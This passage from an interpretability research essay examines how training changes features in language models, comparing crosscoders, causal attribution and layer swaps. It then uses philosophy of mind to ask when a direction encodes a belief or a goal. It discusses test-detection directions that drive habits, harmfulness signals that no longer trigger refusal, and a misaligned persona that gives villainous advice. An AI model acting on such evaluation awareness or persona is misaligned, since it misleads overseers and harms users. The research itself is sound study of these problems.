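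loss = ‖error in hᴬ‖² + ‖error in hᴮ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A latent is *shared* if both of its decoder vectors are long. If one is close to zero in length, the latent appears to exist in only one checkpoint.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses the old concepts behind these latents in new ways, but did not investigate further. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues similarly interpret latents whose decoder vectors have low cosine similarity as the same features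 "used differently".

A few thousand in a million, or a few tenths of a percent, is not a rate of divergence, because the angle between two decoder vectors doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. If a signal moves to a new direction and the components that read it change to match, the decoder vectors differ but the feature does exactly what it did before.

The opposite error is more serious. If training changes only the layers above the crosscoder's, as when the earlier toy model gains a reader, hᴬ and hᴮ are identical on every input. The crosscoder then shows no difference, even though the feature has gained an effect.

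Changes in which inputs activate a feature are also hard to see, because a shared latent has one activation per input for both checkpoints. Suppose a feature responds to villains' quotes in both models, but after fine-tuning it also responds to ordinary questions. The crosscoder can represent the quotes with a shared latent, but that latent cannot be active in B and inactive in A on the same question. The crosscoder therefore needs a second latent for the questions, with a decoder vector only in B, which would make the old feature's response to questions look like a new feature.

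Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced something like this with synthetic data. When features were often active in one model but not the other on the same input, the crosscoder represented them as model-specific, with similar numbers for each model. This could help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of model-specific latents in the two Claude models.

A shared latent's activation may still come mostly from one source. *fmxcoders* found this in crosscoders trained across the layers of one model. Decoder vectors had similar lengths across layers, but a typical latent's activation came mostly from only one or two of them. If the same happens across checkpoints, two long decoder vectors are weak evidence that both models detect the concept.

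### Latents that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can also make a concept present in both models appear as a chat-only latent.

They call one *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent's true contribution to a model's activations has length c whenever it is active, and nothing else can explain that contribution. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length u, it pays (c − u)² in error and λu in penalty, so the best choice is

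u = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2

With λ = 1, a contribution of 2 in the chat model becomes 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes zero. The concept looks new in the chat model, although the base model already represented it at a fifth of the strength.

The other artefact, *latent decoupling*, arises because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths. The penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same inputs, so the loss is no lower with the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

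To detect both problems, they measured how well each chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. For each model, they found the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They also computed this ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed, to identify which artefact is responsible.

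For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed these tests. Replacing the length penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch largely removed the artefacts. The number of "new" features therefore depends on how both the model and the crosscoder were trained.

Minder and colleagues also tested how chat-specific latents affect the output. They added the latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With the improved crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap near the start of the reply, and the other half closed 6%. Because the test used only the chat model's later layers, it shows what the latents do after chat training but not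 whether that effect is new.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used steering and ablation to individually test the three non-shared latents with the largest relative decoder length in each narrowly fine-tuned model. The results are good evidence that those latents matter, but they don't show what happened to the rest of the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has changed. That distinction is essential for determining how common divergence is.

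### Causal contributions during pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each latent contributes at each checkpoint to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject.

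For each latent, they estimated how setting its activity to zero would change

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The increase in m is the latent's *indirect effect* (IE), which is positive if the latent supports the correct verb. They then compared two checkpoints with a score they call RelIE:

RelIE = |IE at B| / (|IE at A| + |IE at B|)

A score of 0 means the latent matters only at A, and 1 means it matters only at B. For three checkpoints, each effect is divided by the sum of all three. The effects are approximated from gradients, because ablating every latent separately would take a lot of compute.

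The features that produce a behaviour can apparently change a lot while the behaviour stays stable. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level until 286 billion. But many of the 100 most important latents mattered at only one of the 4-billion and 286-billion-token checkpoints. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for the word fragment "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it almost stopped mattering and then mattered again.

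RelIE is a better measure of changes in output effect than decoder geometry because it includes the later layers' response. But it combines the size of the signal with the response to it. A latent can reach a RelIE of 1 because its signal did not exist at A, or because A's later layers did not respond to it. Only the second case is a change in output effect alone. Comparing RelIE with the decoder lengths would help to separate the two. A latent with a RelIE near 1 and equally long decoder vectors at both checkpoints would be a good candidate for the second case.

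RelIE also discards the sign of a latent's effect. A latent that helps the correct verb at A and hurts it equally at B scores 0.5, the same as one whose effect never changed. Each latent has a single activity value shared by all the checkpoints, so researchers would still have to measure selectivity separately at each checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked latents over 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, most features changed direction sharply at around training step 1,000. Their directions before and after were nearly orthogonal, and they kept rotating gradually for the rest of training. Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. If rotation is this common in features that persist, a low cosine similarity between a feature's directions at distant checkpoints is poor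 evidence that its role has changed.

Ge and colleagues also estimated contributions to subject–verb agreement, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". At different times, each of three latents connected with the phrase between subject and verb was the largest contributor. The contributions changed repeatedly, as in Bayazit and colleagues' results, but the estimates do not show how often a feature's effect changed while its selectivity stayed the same.

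### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

Most post-training is much shorter than pretraining, and by one measure it hardly changes the activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B model on four tasks, then ran the activations from before and after training through the same sparse autoencoder, which had been trained on the original model.

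The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals in every layer tested. The latents changed much more. The largest difference was in layer 22 of 26, after training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that layer, the raw cosine was 0.960 and the latent cosine was 0.557. In layer 7 of the same model, the values were 0.996 and 0.874.

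Thresholds could exaggerate the change in the latents. This autoencoder sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose ten latents have a threshold of 1, and training lowers five of their inputs from 1.1 to 0.9 and raises the other five from 0.9 to 1.1. The inputs before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the latents have a cosine similarity of 0 because a different five are active. The model's later layers read the residual stream without applying these thresholds, so the change could have little effect on them.

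The raw cosine can also hide a change, because activations often contain a large component that is the same for every input. Suppose this constant part has length 5 and the varying part has length 1 and is orthogonal to it. Replacing the varying part with another of the same length, orthogonal to both, still leaves a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before computing its latents, which may be one reason it detects changes that the raw cosine misses.

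So 0.96 may understate the change and 0.557 may overstate it. Fine-tuning on fifty examples of tool use was enough to lower the latent cosine in layer 22 to 0.873, which suggests the measure is very sensitive. Comparing the latents' inputs before thresholding would show how much of the drop the thresholds cause. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. Neither test would measure the effect on outputs, which Chopra's comparison of activations and latents also leaves out.

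### Swapping the late layers

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measured output effect directly, but for whole blocks of layers. Zhou split a base model and a further-trained descendant at the same depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers. The score Y, measured at the first token where the two models' predictions differ, is the logit of the descendant's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token.

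Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's changes Y by some amount when the early layers come from the base model, and by another when they come from the descendant. Zhou's interaction is the difference:

interaction = change in Y after the descendant's early layers − change in Y after the base model's early layers

In the earlier toy model, the total for a harmful input is w·a + b, where the early layers set the signal a and the late layers set the reader w and the constant b. The interaction is the change in w times the change in a, so it is zero if training changed only the writer or only the reader, and positive if training strengthened both.

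OpenMath2, a mathematics model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, seems to differ from its base model mainly in the late layers. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised Y by 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own, so the base model's early layers already supplied the input the new late layers required.

Added readers, as in Ward and colleagues' account of backtracking, would produce this pattern of a large effect and no interaction. But a change in b would produce it too. The late layers might favour certain tokens in mathematical text without making any new use of a signal from earlier layers.

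Instruction-tuned models usually changed in both parts. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised Y by an average of 0.76 logits when given the base model's states and 2.44 when given their own model's states. Correcting for a possible rotation of the whole residual stream barely changed this difference. Zhou also replaced the state at every token position, which avoids the main weakness of Guo and colleagues' patching experiment.

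A controlled experiment helps explain when a late change can work alone. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, requesting the format in ordinary words for one model and with a meaningless code for the other. The interaction was larger in the models trained on codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and this held in all six pairs of runs. Base models already represent the concept of JSON, but presumably their early layers don't produce a useful signal for an invented code. One-sided changes may therefore be more common when training attaches a new behaviour to a concept the model already represents.

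We can't tell from these results how many features changed in this way. A late block contains thousands of features, and one could gain a reader while another loses one. Zhou also selected tokens on which the two models disagreed, and the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

### Whether any method gives a rate

The methods differ in which side they measure and in what they count.

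| Method | Input side | Output side | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder comparison, Lindsey and colleagues | One activity for both checkpoints | Not measured | Latents whose decoder length or angle differs |
| Latent patching, Minder and colleagues | One activity for both checkpoints | Effect of groups of latents in the chat model | Share of the gap in predictions |
| RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues | One activity for all checkpoints | Estimated effect at each checkpoint | Relative contribution to one task |
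| Frozen dictionary, Chopra | Activity at each checkpoint | Not measured | Average similarity of activations or latents |
| Late-layer swap, Zhou | Not measured | Effect of all late layers together | Logits at selected tokens |

None of these cases shows how often training changes what a feature does without changing what it responds to, or the reverse. The closest figure is the count of a few thousand low-cosine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. That count can include features that rotated together with the later components that read them, and it can miss features for which only those components changed.

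Other studies report shares that depend on a chosen cutoff. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues compared dictionaries from before and after language models learned to process images. They classified about 5%, 13% and 20% of features in three models as adapted. To qualify, a feature had to respond to visual input and be among the quarter whose directions had rotated most, so the share could not exceed 25% however much training had changed the features. They ablated some of the adapted features and found specific losses in spatial reasoning and text recognition, but they had selected those features for their link to the task.

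*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) sorted crosscoder latents by decoder length and angle for six preference-training methods in three small models. Every method preserved most of the original features. This agrees with the Claude result that most shared directions stay aligned, but Sinha and colleagues did no causal tests, so we don't know how many of the preserved features kept their effect.

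Estimating how often training causes such changes would also require a baseline, because detection and steering may transfer differently for reasons unrelated to training. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between unrelated models from three families, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. Difference-in-means vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. The same pattern between two checkpoints may therefore partly reflect how probing and steering work, rather than training.

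The most direct way to estimate how common these changes are would be to sample features at random and measure each one's selectivity and output effect at both checkpoints. Repeating the measurements on two nearly identical checkpoints would show how much difference noise alone produces. The sample should include only features with a measurable effect in at least one checkpoint, because a feature that does nothing in either can't reveal a change in its effect. The sample wouldn't have to be enormous, since if none of 300 features changed in one measure but not the other, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

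## Which side should decide whether a model has a goal

Researchers could find every one-sided change and still not know how to describe them. Names such as "evaluation awareness" and "misaligned persona" imply that a model believes or wants something. If a direction still responds to harmful requests but no longer leads to refusal, researchers could say that the model no longer recognises harm, or that it recognises harm but doesn't act on it. The choice depends on what makes an internal state a belief or a goal.

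Philosophers have long debated this question, mostly with humans and animals in mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two kinds of principles behind most of their theories. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so its content depends on what happens upstream of it. According to use principles, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it causes downstream. The two kinds correspond closely to input selectivity and output effect.

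Finding a concept inside a model is not enough to establish that the model has a goal. As Chalmers points out, a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, or it might have an earthquake as its goal. He uses "goal" broadly enough that a thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal. In this sense, a language model could have goals whether or not it has a mind.

### What a state tracks

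On the simplest account, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this tradition with probing, because a successful probe shows that the activations carry information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

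H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If half of a set of prompts are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful is one bit. A direction that separates the two groups perfectly removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) uses probes to put a lower limit on this quantity. On average, a probe's prediction loss can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. A loss of 0.2 bits on these prompts would therefore mean the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

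But carrying information is an easy condition to meet. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. It is also hard to tell which property a state tracks when several occur together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements. The harmfulness directions may likewise partly track topic or vocabulary.

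Goals pose a further problem for tracking because a goal can be active whatever the input is. In the earlier toy model of refusal, the constant b pushes towards compliance on every prompt. It affects every decision but carries no information about the prompt, so a probe can't find it by comparing prompts. Chalmers notes that training a probe also requires labelled examples, and researchers have no independent labels for a model's goals.

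### What a state does

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world match it.

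In a 1987 paper on motivation, Michael Smith restated the difference between belief and desire in terms of what each state causes. When someone perceives that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose the person to make p true.

One could try Smith's test on a direction by giving the model text in which p is false and checking whether the signal persists. But a signal that responds to input could still be a goal, because a transformer computes its activations from its weights and the text, so a goal that comes from an instruction also responds to input. Yetman suggests that direction of fit may apply to simple internal states as well as to full beliefs and desires, but his account covers only states that are supposed to match the world.

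In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan explained a signal's meaning by how its consumers respond to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. On Millikan's account, the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms, because taking cover serves its purpose only when there is danger.

In a neural network, the consumers of a signal are the components that read a direction. If training gives them a new function, Millikan's account allows the signal's meaning to change, even though the same inputs still produce it. Yetman, by contrast, argues that a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. If he is right, changing how a network uses a signal need not change what the signal represents.

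### Requiring both

Fred Dretske combined the two sides in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and engineers connect it to the furnace switch for that reason. Dretske argued that learning can similarly take a state inside an animal that already indicates some condition and give it control over a movement *because* of what it indicates. By contrast, a soprano's singing can shatter a glass whatever the words mean, so their meaning doesn't explain why the glass breaks.

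This closely resembles training that makes another part of the model read an existing direction. On Dretske's account, indicators normally acquire functions through this kind of one-sided change. It is hard to show that training connected the direction to the behaviour because of what the direction indicates, rather than because of something that merely accompanied it.

Harding turns a similar view into tests. She proposes that activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

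- **Information:** they carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** they could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test whether a model uses some information, one would remove it while leaving information about every other property unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. The information has to be removed in every form that later layers might plausibly decode. If one form remains, the output may not change, and one could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the information. If the removal also disturbs another property, the output may get worse for that reason, and one could wrongly conclude that the model did use it.

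Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If the model's activations mark "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that one property should improve its judgement. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies these criteria to experiments on grammar and concludes that the experiments provide preliminary evidence of representation.

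Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights, so a change between two checkpoints need not count against attributing a belief at either one.

### Looking at the whole system

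Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Each belief or desire need not correspond to a separate internal state. A model's behaviour would then decide whether it has a goal, rather than either side of a direction, though both sides could help explain that behaviour.

Chalmers says such behaviour-based programmes have gradually fallen out of favour. He prefers an approach closer to that of the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about that person. For a neural network, those facts would include its weights and activations.

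Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges that a certain queen move will probably win, so it adopts the goal of making that move. Without that judgement, the goal of winning wouldn't explain the move.

He also distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. So a signal along a direction could be at most an active goal, while a standing goal would be in the weights that produce the signal or act on it.

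### The argument for use

The case for putting output effect first is short:

1. We attribute goals to a system to explain and predict its actions.
2. A signal that has no influence on a system's actions explains none of them.
3. So a signal's selectivity alone cannot establish that it is a goal.

The conclusion fits the earlier caution about probes, which Belinkov (2021) also gives in *Probing Classifiers*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The interventions were far more discriminating than the probes and showed that only a few locations stored the information in a way that affected the output.

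The first premise is plausible, but people can have goals they never act on. Someone may want to emigrate but never be able to afford it. "Influence" in the second premise therefore has to include effects on what the system would do in other circumstances, which is much harder to test than what it does on a fixed set of prompts.

The first premise is about prediction as well as explanation, while the second is only about explanation. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. Similarly, projections on a refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls even in models where ablating the direction had the opposite of the expected effect. A signal with no effect of its own can therefore be evidence of a goal encoded elsewhere and be useful for monitoring.

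It is also hard to show that a signal has no influence. Steering may have no effect because it is too weak to pass a threshold or because the behaviour also requires a second signal. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the model may also represent the same feature somewhere else, or components that are normally inactive may take over after an intervention. A null result supports the second premise's condition only if the experiment has accounted for these possibilities.

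The argument shows that a signal must affect the model's output to be a goal, but not that every signal with an effect is one. Beliefs, habits and many other things also need some effect on behaviour.

### Steering through unused pathways

An intervention can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this for activation patching along a single direction. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector v, one replaces only B's projection on v:

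h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Suppose the activations have two axes, and later layers respond to the second but ignore the first. The two prompts' activations differ along the first axis and are both zero on the second. Let these activations be h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and let v point halfway between the two axes. Replacing h_B's component along v with h_A's then gives a patched activation of (0, 1).

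The patch has turned a difference that normally has no effect on the model's output into a signal on an axis that is normally inactive. The output changes, so v appears to carry the information that the model uses to distinguish the prompts. But patching along either axis separately would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models. In one experiment, patching along a direction inside an MLP layer changed the model's answer to a factual question. The effect disappeared when they patched only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output. Replacing the layer's entire activation had almost no effect either.

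MLP layers are prone to this because they have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 medium, 4,096 neurons write to a stream of 1,024 dimensions, so there are at least 3,072 independent ways to change the neurons' activations without changing what they write. Makelov and colleagues think patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and recommend also using other methods to check what a direction does.

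In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They show that patching only the readable part can also make a genuine direction look spurious. Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and output weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. When the input is 1, patching in that unit's activation from an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching only the readable part of its axis changes the output to 1.8.

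Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. When a model had to choose between two names, the patches in MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had used a graded score, which can detect changes too small to alter the answer. However, their patches for factual questions did change answers. The reply shows that their test is not conclusive, but it doesn't rule out effects through normally inactive pathways. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of such an effect as an interesting discovery about the network, but a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate can't explain ordinary behaviour.

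Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a more general version of this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They tested three common intervention methods, including patching with a difference in means, and found that all three pushed activations outside their normal distribution.

Patching can produce an activation outside the model's normal range even when each patched value is normal in itself. Suppose a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues argue that such a change is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

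This problem affects some steering results more than others. Neither prompt in Makelov and colleagues' example produces a signal along the silent axis, so a difference in means computed from those prompts would have no component along it. Apart from sampling error, a difference in means therefore avoids this exact problem in the checkpoint it came from. It loses that protection when researchers move it to another checkpoint, where the same prompts may not produce the same differences. Vectors trained to maximise an effect also lack the protection, as does Cao and colleagues' difference vector.

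Strong steering can push the model into an unusual state, even along a safe direction. Removing the signal on prompts that normally produce it is a better test of whether the model relies on it. If behaviour changes and the ablation doesn't disturb much else, that suggests the signal was affecting behaviour before the intervention.

### Effects that are not goals

Beliefs affect actions too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a prompt about someone who is going out in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might recommend the newspaper, even though its goal is still to keep the person dry. They also point out that true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to tell the truth or to deceive.

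Telling a belief from a goal requires varying both. Suppose a model has to choose between two roads, only one of which is sheltered from the rain.

| Road the model believes is sheltered | Goal is to stay dry | Goal is to get wet |
|---|---|---|
| Left | goes left | goes right |
| Right | goes right | goes left |

If a model's goal is to stay dry and it believes the left road is sheltered, changing either the goal or the belief makes it go right, so steering in this one situation can't show which of them a direction encodes. But a direction for "the left road is sheltered" should push the model left when its goal is to stay dry and right when its goal is to get wet. A direction for staying dry should push it towards whichever road it believes is sheltered.

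Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test works similarly. The effect of the harmfulness direction depends on what the task requires, as we would expect if it represented a belief that the request is harmful.

The refusal direction, by contrast, makes "No" more likely even when that answer is wrong. A goal of preventing harm would not obviously explain this, so the direction looks more like a command to reply in a certain way.

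It makes even less sense to call a switch for a single phrase a goal. The mathematics vector that mainly promoted "To" has a clear effect on the output, but describing it as a goal of writing "To" explains nothing more. Chalmers similarly argues that a feature that is active when a model is being sycophantic may correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour without the model having sycophancy as a goal, or even a concept of it.

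### What the accounts imply for the cases

The table applies the four accounts to four of the directions. Where the evidence is incomplete, the verdict assumes its most likely reading.

| Direction and training | What it tracks | What it does | Both together | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, after distillation | Probably the same thing as before | Gains a role in reconsidering | An existing indicator gains a function | Backtracking helps to solve problems |
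| Test detection, after training a habit | Explicit statements about testing | Gains control of a habit | The clearest case of an indicator gaining a function | A habit, with no further goal needed |
| Harmfulness, after fine-tuning | Still harm, or its usual topics | No longer leads to refusal | Depends on the task | No sign of a goal of avoiding harm when the model complies |
| Misaligned persona, after bad advice | Now active on more inputs | Still produces a villain's answers | May misrepresent who is speaking | A broad pattern that could be a goal or a role |

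For backtracking, the accounts differ on whether the direction's meaning has changed. On a tracking account, the meaning is the same if the direction still responds to the same text. On Millikan's account, it may have acquired a new meaning, something like "this approach needs another look". Dretske's account would require evidence that reasoning training recruited the direction because it indicated a problem, and a direction that mainly tracked position in the text wouldn't meet that requirement.

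The direction is not a goal under any of these readings. Low confidence also makes reasoning models backtrack, but low confidence is a judgement that the current answer may be wrong, which is closer to a belief than a goal. If the model has a relevant goal, that goal is more likely to be reaching the correct answer, with backtracking as a means to it.

Test detection fits Dretske's account better, because the training documents explicitly linked being tested with type hints or section signs. Researchers could check whether this link explains the result by training another copy on documents that link type hints with something else, such as prompts about the weather. If the test vector controlled type hints only in the first copy, the fact that it indicates testing would help explain why it came to control them. In the section-sign model, though, the vector mostly failed to predict the section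 sign, so it may capture only part of what training linked to using the sign.

Even a successful control experiment wouldn't show that the model has the goal of passing tests. One could test for the goal by telling the type-hint model that the fictional company Wood Labs marks down code with type hints. If the model had the goal of doing well and believed this, it should leave them out. If it kept writing them, that would suggest it writes them out of habit.

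The accounts disagree most about harmfulness. On a tracking account, the model still represents harm if the old direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. On Harding's account, the answer depends on the task. The fine-tuned model might use the signal to answer whether a request is dangerous but not to decide whether to comply, in which case the signal would represent harm only for the first task.

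We also don't know whether the fine-tuned model has lost a goal of avoiding harm. A person on a diet who eats cake may still want to lose weight, because one desire can outweigh another. Similarly, if fine-tuning strengthened compliance but left intact the components that read the harmfulness signal, the model could still have the goal even though that goal no longer determines its replies. If fine-tuning removed those components, the goal is probably gone.

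Fine-tuning changed the persona latent on the input side, making it active more often. On a use account, its content is probably the same as before. The original GPT-4o also gave villainous answers when researchers added the latent's direction, but nobody would conclude from this that the original model had the goal of harming its users. A model that has read many stories can portray a villain, and steering can reveal that ability even if the model has no such goal.

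Under Harding's misrepresentation test, whether the latent is right or wrong here depends on whose measure of a good answer one uses. If the latent stands for "a bad character is speaking", its activity on a harmless question looks like an error, and subtracting it makes the answers better by most people's standards. But fine-tuning rewarded bad advice, and adding the latent made the original model better at predicting the fine-tuning data. Harding defines misrepresentation relative to a task, which makes this dependence explicit.

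Of the four cases, the misaligned persona is the best candidate for a goal on Dennett's account, because the malicious answers extend far beyond the training topics. But the evidence is mostly answers to single questions, and the steered model tended to sound like a comic villain. A model playing a character would give the same answers. Longer tasks would show whether the model also takes consistent steps towards some harmful outcome.

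### Three claims and the evidence for them

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers separate three claims that a name like "the misaligned-persona feature" runs together.

The claim that *the model registers X* needs evidence from the input side, such as a fixed direction or probe that separates new examples of X from examples without it. The examples should also separate X from whatever usually accompanies it, as the reworded harmful requests did for harmfulness. Steering isn't necessary, because a model can register something without acting on it. But Herrmann and Levinstein would call the state a belief only if it also guides the output.

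Another claim is that *this direction changes Y at this checkpoint*. The evidence for it comes from interventions at a range of strengths, with suitable controls. The claim should specify the prompts and the checkpoint. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes whether a model already uses a property from whether fine-tuning could make it do so. The effect of a direction in a reasoning model therefore doesn't show that the base model used it.

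The claim that intervening on a direction changes the model's output holds even if the intervention works through a pathway that is normally inactive. Claiming that the direction explains the model's ordinary behaviour also requires showing that ordinary inputs produce enough of the signal to have the effect, and that removing the signal from those inputs changes what the model does.

The strongest claim is that *the model pursues Z*. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which a squirrel reliably reaches a bird feeder under different conditions. Attributing a goal to the squirrel explains all of its routes at once, whereas a list of its movements would need a new entry for each route. For a language model, similar evidence would be finding different ways to bring about Z, continuing to try when one fails, and switching when it learns that another works better.

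A model could meet this standard even if no single direction encoded the goal. Preference training reduced toxicity through small changes in many neurons, and a goal could be spread across many neurons too. Failing to find a goal direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no goal.

If researchers do have a candidate direction, they can test whether its effect follows the goal or a particular action. Suppose an agent can choose between actions 1 and 2, and the prompt says which of them leads to Z. They would steer with the direction in both versions of the task and measure the change in the log-odds of choosing action 1:

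score = change when action 1 leads to Z − change when action 2 leads to Z

A switch for action 1 might raise the log-odds by 2 in both versions, for a score of zero. A signal for pursuing Z might raise them by 2 when action 1 leads to Z and lower them by 2 when action 2 does, for a score of 4. A signal that makes the model attend more to the prompt's information could also score above zero if the model was already pursuing Z. Repeating the test with an instruction to prevent Z would help distinguish the two signals, because the attention signal should then push the model away from Z, while the signal for pursuing Z should still push it towards Z.
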